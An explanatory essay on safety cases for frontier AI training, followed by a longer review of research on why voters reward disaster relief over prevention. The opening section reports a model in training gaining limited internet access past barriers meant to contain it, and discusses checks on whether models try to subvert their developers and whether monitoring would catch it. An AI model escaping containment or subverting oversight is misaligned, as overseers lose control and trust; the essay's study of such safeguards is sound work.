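OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow.

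An OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet despite barriers meant to prevent it. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. A safety case for that training run would almost certainly have claimed that the barriers worked, and this one event would have refuted that claim.

Under the proposal, a safety case has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must then write a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such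 as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

The dissent report is a good remedy for the mistake in the Nimrod case, because it makes someone responsible for arguing that the system is dangerous. The rule on pausing also partly meets the reviewers' request that DeepMind specify what would invalidate its argument. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to a model's later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

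The authors, the dissenters and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so outside checks matter. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will assess its work from inside. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
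- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record of no attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attempt. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is about 24 person-months if they are there full time, compared with about four for the review of DeepMind's case.

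Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was too narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to staff is important because employees may know of doubts that the people writing a safety case didn't think of or chose to leave out.

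Dissent reports will also be of little use if employees are afraid to write them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI fired them abruptly and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. Their letter gives only their side of the dispute.

### Whether an incomplete argument is worth having

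Safety cases for AI face the same objection as tests, that finite evidence can't cover everything a general-purpose model might do. The warehouse robot's safety case relied on a complete list of the ways the robot could hit someone, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. DeepMind's reviewers pointed out, for example, that an unreliable model could cause severe harm without scheming, and that it was unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

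Navaie accepts the objection and replies that the aim should be a record outsiders can inspect and challenge, rather than a certificate of safety. The DeepMind review supports this reply. DeepMind had written down its premise about human oversight, so six people working part-time could find it and show it was weak. Meta's single sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 gave outsiders nothing comparable to examine.

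But the Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none. The reply therefore holds only if those who write a safety case take their own doubts seriously and someone can reject the argument. On the first condition, Navaie found that papers on AI alignment hardly ever list their remaining uncertainties systematically or estimate how large they are.

Developers can also reduce the problem by making narrower claims. "This model is safe" covers every future use, while "this model can't reach the internet during the next month of training" covers a limited period and far fewer possible failures. The narrower claim can still be wrong, as OpenAI found in September, but engineers know how to test it and can tell when it has failed.

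An outsider judging whether a company's safety cases are meaningful could start by asking how many the company has rejected. OpenAI says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards would take more time. This is some evidence that its reviews can end in a refusal.

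## Whether people give credit for prevention

A regulator can require a safety case before a system goes into use, but many other precautions, such as levees and flood warnings, depend on politicians who have to win elections. If voters reward them for helping after a disaster but not for preventing one, they have a reason to spend too little on prevention.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, concluded from election returns that American voters reward the incumbent party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Later surveys that asked people what they wanted found much more support for prevention.

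### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra used data on nearly all of America's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included grants for clearing debris and payments to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

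They then estimated how the vote for the president's party moved with each kind of spending:

vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county effect covers anything about a county that stays the same, such as lying on a hurricane coast, and the year effect covers anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as the economy. For relief, preparedness and damage, the model uses the logarithm of dollars per person (plus one dollar, so that zero dollars counts as zero).

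The estimate for b was 0.454, which means that the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. At that rate, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for c was −0.136, which was not significantly different from zero.

This null result is much more informative than the one from the laboratory trial of AI help. The 95% interval for c runs from about −0.34 to 0.07. Even at the top of that range, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would have gained the president's party only about 0.12 points. Voters may have slightly rewarded or punished preparedness, but they did not reward it nearly as much as relief.

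The estimate for relief is less reliable because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties received 1.8% more relief for every percentage point they had given the president's party at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra allowed for that, but presidents may also send money where their support is already growing, which would make relief look more effective at winning votes than it is.

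### Fifteen dollars saved for each dollar spent

Voters' indifference to preparedness matters only if preparedness reduces damage. To estimate whether it does, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for earlier damage and relief. They found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending led to about 0.105% less damage.

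Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, and 1% more preparedness spending would have prevented about $49.4 million of it. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% would have cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar would therefore have prevented about $7.37 of damage in one election cycle.

A levee goes on protecting people after that, though less well as it ages. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and a depreciation rate of 6%. Over four years, these shrink the value of the benefit by a factor of 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. Adding up all future cycles gives

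7.37/1.47 + 7.37/1.47² + 7.37/1.47³ + … = 7.37/(1.47 − 1) ≈ $15

The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, so preparedness would have been worth its cost even at the bottom of the range. But the estimated saving is an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. The calculation also applies a percentage estimated across all counties to the national total. This requires assuming that preparedness reduced damage by the same proportion in the few places that suffered the worst disasters.

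Voters could in principle reward preparedness without hearing about it, by noticing that a storm did less damage. *Learning about voter rationality* (2023) presents a model in which this is reasonable, because hurricane damage depends partly on how well officials maintained infrastructure and prepared for emergencies, so voters can learn something about the officials' quality from it. In Healy and Malhotra's data, however, damage had no significant effect on the vote. Even at the upper end of their estimate, the reduction in damage from doubling preparedness would have gained the president's party less than 0.02 points.

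### Five possible reasons

Healy and Malhotra listed five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness, and tested most of them:

| Reason | Why preparedness would win fewer votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collectiveness | Relief often pays individuals, while preparedness benefits whole communities | Partly supported: only relief paid to individuals won votes |
| Observability and media attention | Voters and journalists notice relief more | Larger projects won no more votes than smaller ones; media coverage not measured |
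| Temporal attribution | The benefit may come after the politician has left office | Projects begun and finished within one term won no votes either |
| Counterfactual calculation (the unobservable one) | Voters can't see what the disaster would have done without the spending | Not tested separately |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care most about immediate benefits | Spending in the last year had about the same effect as spending over three years |

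Collective relief such as debris removal won no detectable votes, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a reward about half as large as the one for payments to individuals. People can see debris in the street and see that it has gone, so this result suggests that being unable to see the harm prevented is not the only reason voters fail to reward prevention. They may simply have rewarded money that they received themselves. Payments to individuals made up only 0.4% of preparedness spending, which is too little to show whether such payments would also have won votes.

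The test for shortsightedness also covers only memory of past spending. It shows that voters did not forget spending from two or three years earlier, but people can remember the past and still care little about a flood that may come in 20 years.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offered an explanation in which voters make no mistake at all. In their mathematical model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. The argument goes roughly like this:

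1. Some incumbents want to serve the public, while others want to enrich themselves or their friends.
2. Prevention spending gives self-interested politicians an opportunity, for example to award a contract for an unnecessary levee. Voters can't easily tell whether a levee was necessary.
3. Heavy spending therefore makes voters suspect the incumbent's motives, and they would rather try someone else.
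4. Incumbents expect this, so even the public-spirited ones spend less than would be good for voters.
5. Voters know they are getting too little prevention, but they re-elect the incumbent because spending little gives them no reason for suspicion.

Suppose voters think that 80% of politicians are public-spirited. Public-spirited incumbents spend heavily 30% of the time, when the danger justifies it, and self-interested ones do so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an incumbent who spends heavily has only a 57% chance of being public-spirited, while an unknown challenger has an 80% chance. Voters might therefore vote the incumbent out even if they are glad to have the levee. If public-spirited incumbents react by spending heavily only 5% of the time, the chance that a heavy spender is one of them falls to 18%, which gives them even more reason to hold back. (These numbers are invented.)

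Election returns can hardly test this prediction. If incumbents avoid heavy spending because voters would punish it, there will be few heavy spenders for voters to punish. Healy and Malhotra's slightly negative estimate for preparedness spending is consistent with the model, but also with voters never noticing the spending.

A laboratory experiment provides better evidence for the claim about suspicion. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) had people play a game in which citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Only the leader knew how much prevention cost, and could exaggerate the amount. When the rules let leaders profit from excess contributions, citizens trusted them less and contributed less. This was a reasonable response to the leaders' incentives, but the players had been told what those incentives were, and voters usually have to guess.

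### What people say they want

For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, and the 95% interval excluded 50%.

Researchers disagree about what this number means. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that it is below half. But they also report that from 1985 to 2010 the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, which puts preparedness at about 3% of the total. Respondents who chose 48% therefore wanted a much larger share than the government provided.

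Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a local dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support averaged 63 on a scale from 10 to 100 when the dam cost $14 million, and rose by only about five points when it cost $2 million. Support for preparedness was no higher among people who had suffered a disaster, but it was higher among patient people, which is some evidence for shortsightedness as an explanation.

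In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that voters strongly favour prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

People often give pollsters the answer that sounds responsible, so Gilens and colleagues checked whether these opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Respondents also read arguments for both sides, and support for putting prevention first was still 17 points higher afterwards than support for putting relief first, compared with 19 points when people had read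 arguments for only one side. Respondents did not find the possibility of corruption or waste an especially strong reason to prefer relief, which counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

Gilens and colleagues tested whether these opinions would affect votes by describing hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or relief, and others had not. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. It increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

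They also looked for real votes, and found 12 state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Eleven were referendums that legislatures put on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 98%. Legislatures may also avoid holding votes they expect to lose, although that applies to other subjects too.

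One of the measures was a 2006 California bond issue for flood control. In a statewide poll two weeks before the vote, 60% of those with an opinion supported it, and 64% of voters then approved it. But the vote came about a year after Hurricane Katrina, and the argument printed on the ballot mentioned the hurricane, so the result may show that people will pay for prevention when a recent disaster elsewhere has made the danger vivid.

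Healy and Malhotra suggest that this effect fades quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, so the true fall was probably smaller.

### Whether the findings conflict

Both sets of results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Healy and Malhotra counted votes for the president's party whether or not voters knew about the spending, while Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done.

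If one voter in 100 had heard about preparedness spending in their county and reacted as strongly as the survey respondents, the president's party would have gained about 0.1 points, too little for Healy and Malhotra to detect. If one in ten had heard, the gain would have been about one point, and they would probably have found it. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about a hypothetical governor, not a real president. But it is plausible that hardly anyone had heard, since preparedness spending, excluding grants for firefighting, never exceeded $1.59 per person over the three years before an election.

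Ignorance of the spending may not be the whole explanation, though. People are more likely to hear about large projects, but those won no more votes than small ones.

Survey respondents also didn't have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether the spending prevented any harm. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", and Bechtel and Mannino said how much damage the dam would prevent. Someone looking at a levee after ten dry years isn't told what it prevented. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people value preventing harm, but not that they can recognise when a politician has done it. If they can't, telling them about the spending may win fewer votes than the candidate test suggests, and they could still dismiss a levee that worked, as in the preparedness paradox.

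### What politicians think voters want

Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Gilens and colleagues add that, in the same research, people who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief thought it should spend about six times as much on each.

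Those legislators could be wrong about whether voters want prevention and still be right to expect no votes for it, if voters never find out who provided it. Their expectation can also help to bring about that result, because a politician who expects no credit has little reason to publicise the work, and voters can't give credit for work they don't hear about.

Gilens and colleagues cite evidence from Canada that fits this account. Local politicians who believed that voters look beyond the short term supported long-term investments more than other politicians did. Alternatively, politicians who favour such investments may like to think that voters agree with them.

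### Learning from what is absent

Even well-informed voters may find it hard to give credit for prevention, because people learn more easily from things that are present than from things that are absent. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed only in one mark. The pigeons learned readily when the display with the mark signalled food, but many failed to learn when the display without it signalled food. In 1980, Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst reported a similar pattern in adult humans, who struggled to discover a rule that depended on a symbol being missing.

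The two versions of the task contain the same information, so a perfect reasoner would find them equally easy. Likewise, a flood in an unprotected town and a dry street in a protected one can be equally good evidence that a levee works, but only the flood gives people something to notice. Voters can notice failure. Gilens and colleagues describe a survey in a large American city that had flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most respondents had a view about whether government policies had made their neighbourhood more or less prepared, and these views were associated with opposition to the mayor.

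The laboratory effect may still explain little about elections. Pigeons and students learn over many trials with immediate feedback, whereas most towns rarely face a serious flood. The effect also concerns how people discover a rule for themselves. Someone who already knows what the absence of a flood would mean can use that information, which may be why respondents readily supported prevention once a survey had described it.

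### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell people how much damage prevention can avoid. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their respondents that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $49 million of the $100 million budget, compared with $44 million among respondents who were not told this. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

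This is good evidence that such information changes opinions a little. But the information described a harm that everyone had seen on television and that preparedness could have prevented, and respondents chose a budget rather than a candidate. The experiment doesn't show whether people would believe a claim about a disaster that never happened, or reward the politician who made the claim.

Information can also change officials' views. In an experiment that Gilens and colleagues cite, researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase. This story, too, was about a failure. If suspicion is the obstacle, the laboratory game suggests that stopping leaders from profiting would help, but nobody has shown that anti-corruption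 rules increase votes for a levee.

Project Impact, a federal programme in the late 1990s, came closer to testing a remedy in real elections. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the government chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways. The new administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People credited the programme with limiting the damage.

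### Remedies that people have only proposed

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes advice from Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors. He thinks voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. This is a sensible reading of the surveys, but they didn't test those three conditions together. Gilens and colleagues also want journalists to cover prevention more, so that voters know whom to reward.

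Governments could go further and publish an estimate of avoided losses after each storm, as researchers did for Nepal's strengthened schools. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment suggests this could help, but it didn't test such estimates. The accuracy of the estimates is a bigger worry. Estimates of what COVID-19 vaccines prevented differed about eightfold between models, and an agency that reports on its own success has a reason to prefer the larger number. Estimates would be more trustworthy if someone independent produced them using a method chosen before the storm and reported them with a range.

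The feature-positive effect suggests that officials should show people visible evidence that prevention worked. After a wildfire, a town could publish photographs of certified houses that survived alongside uncertified ones that burned. After a flood, it could mark on the levee how high the water rose, so residents could compare that height with their own doorsteps. People can check a high-water mark for themselves, unlike an estimate in dollars, but this kind of evidence is available only when the hazard arrives and the defence holds.

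Each of these remedies could also direct credit to the wrong precautions. Healy and Malhotra point out that the United States invested heavily, perhaps too heavily, in airport security after September 11, and that this security is much more visible than most protection against natural disasters. If voters reward the prevention they can see, politicians may choose the most visible measures over the most effective ones. A published estimate could limit this only if it sometimes showed that a popular measure had prevented very little.
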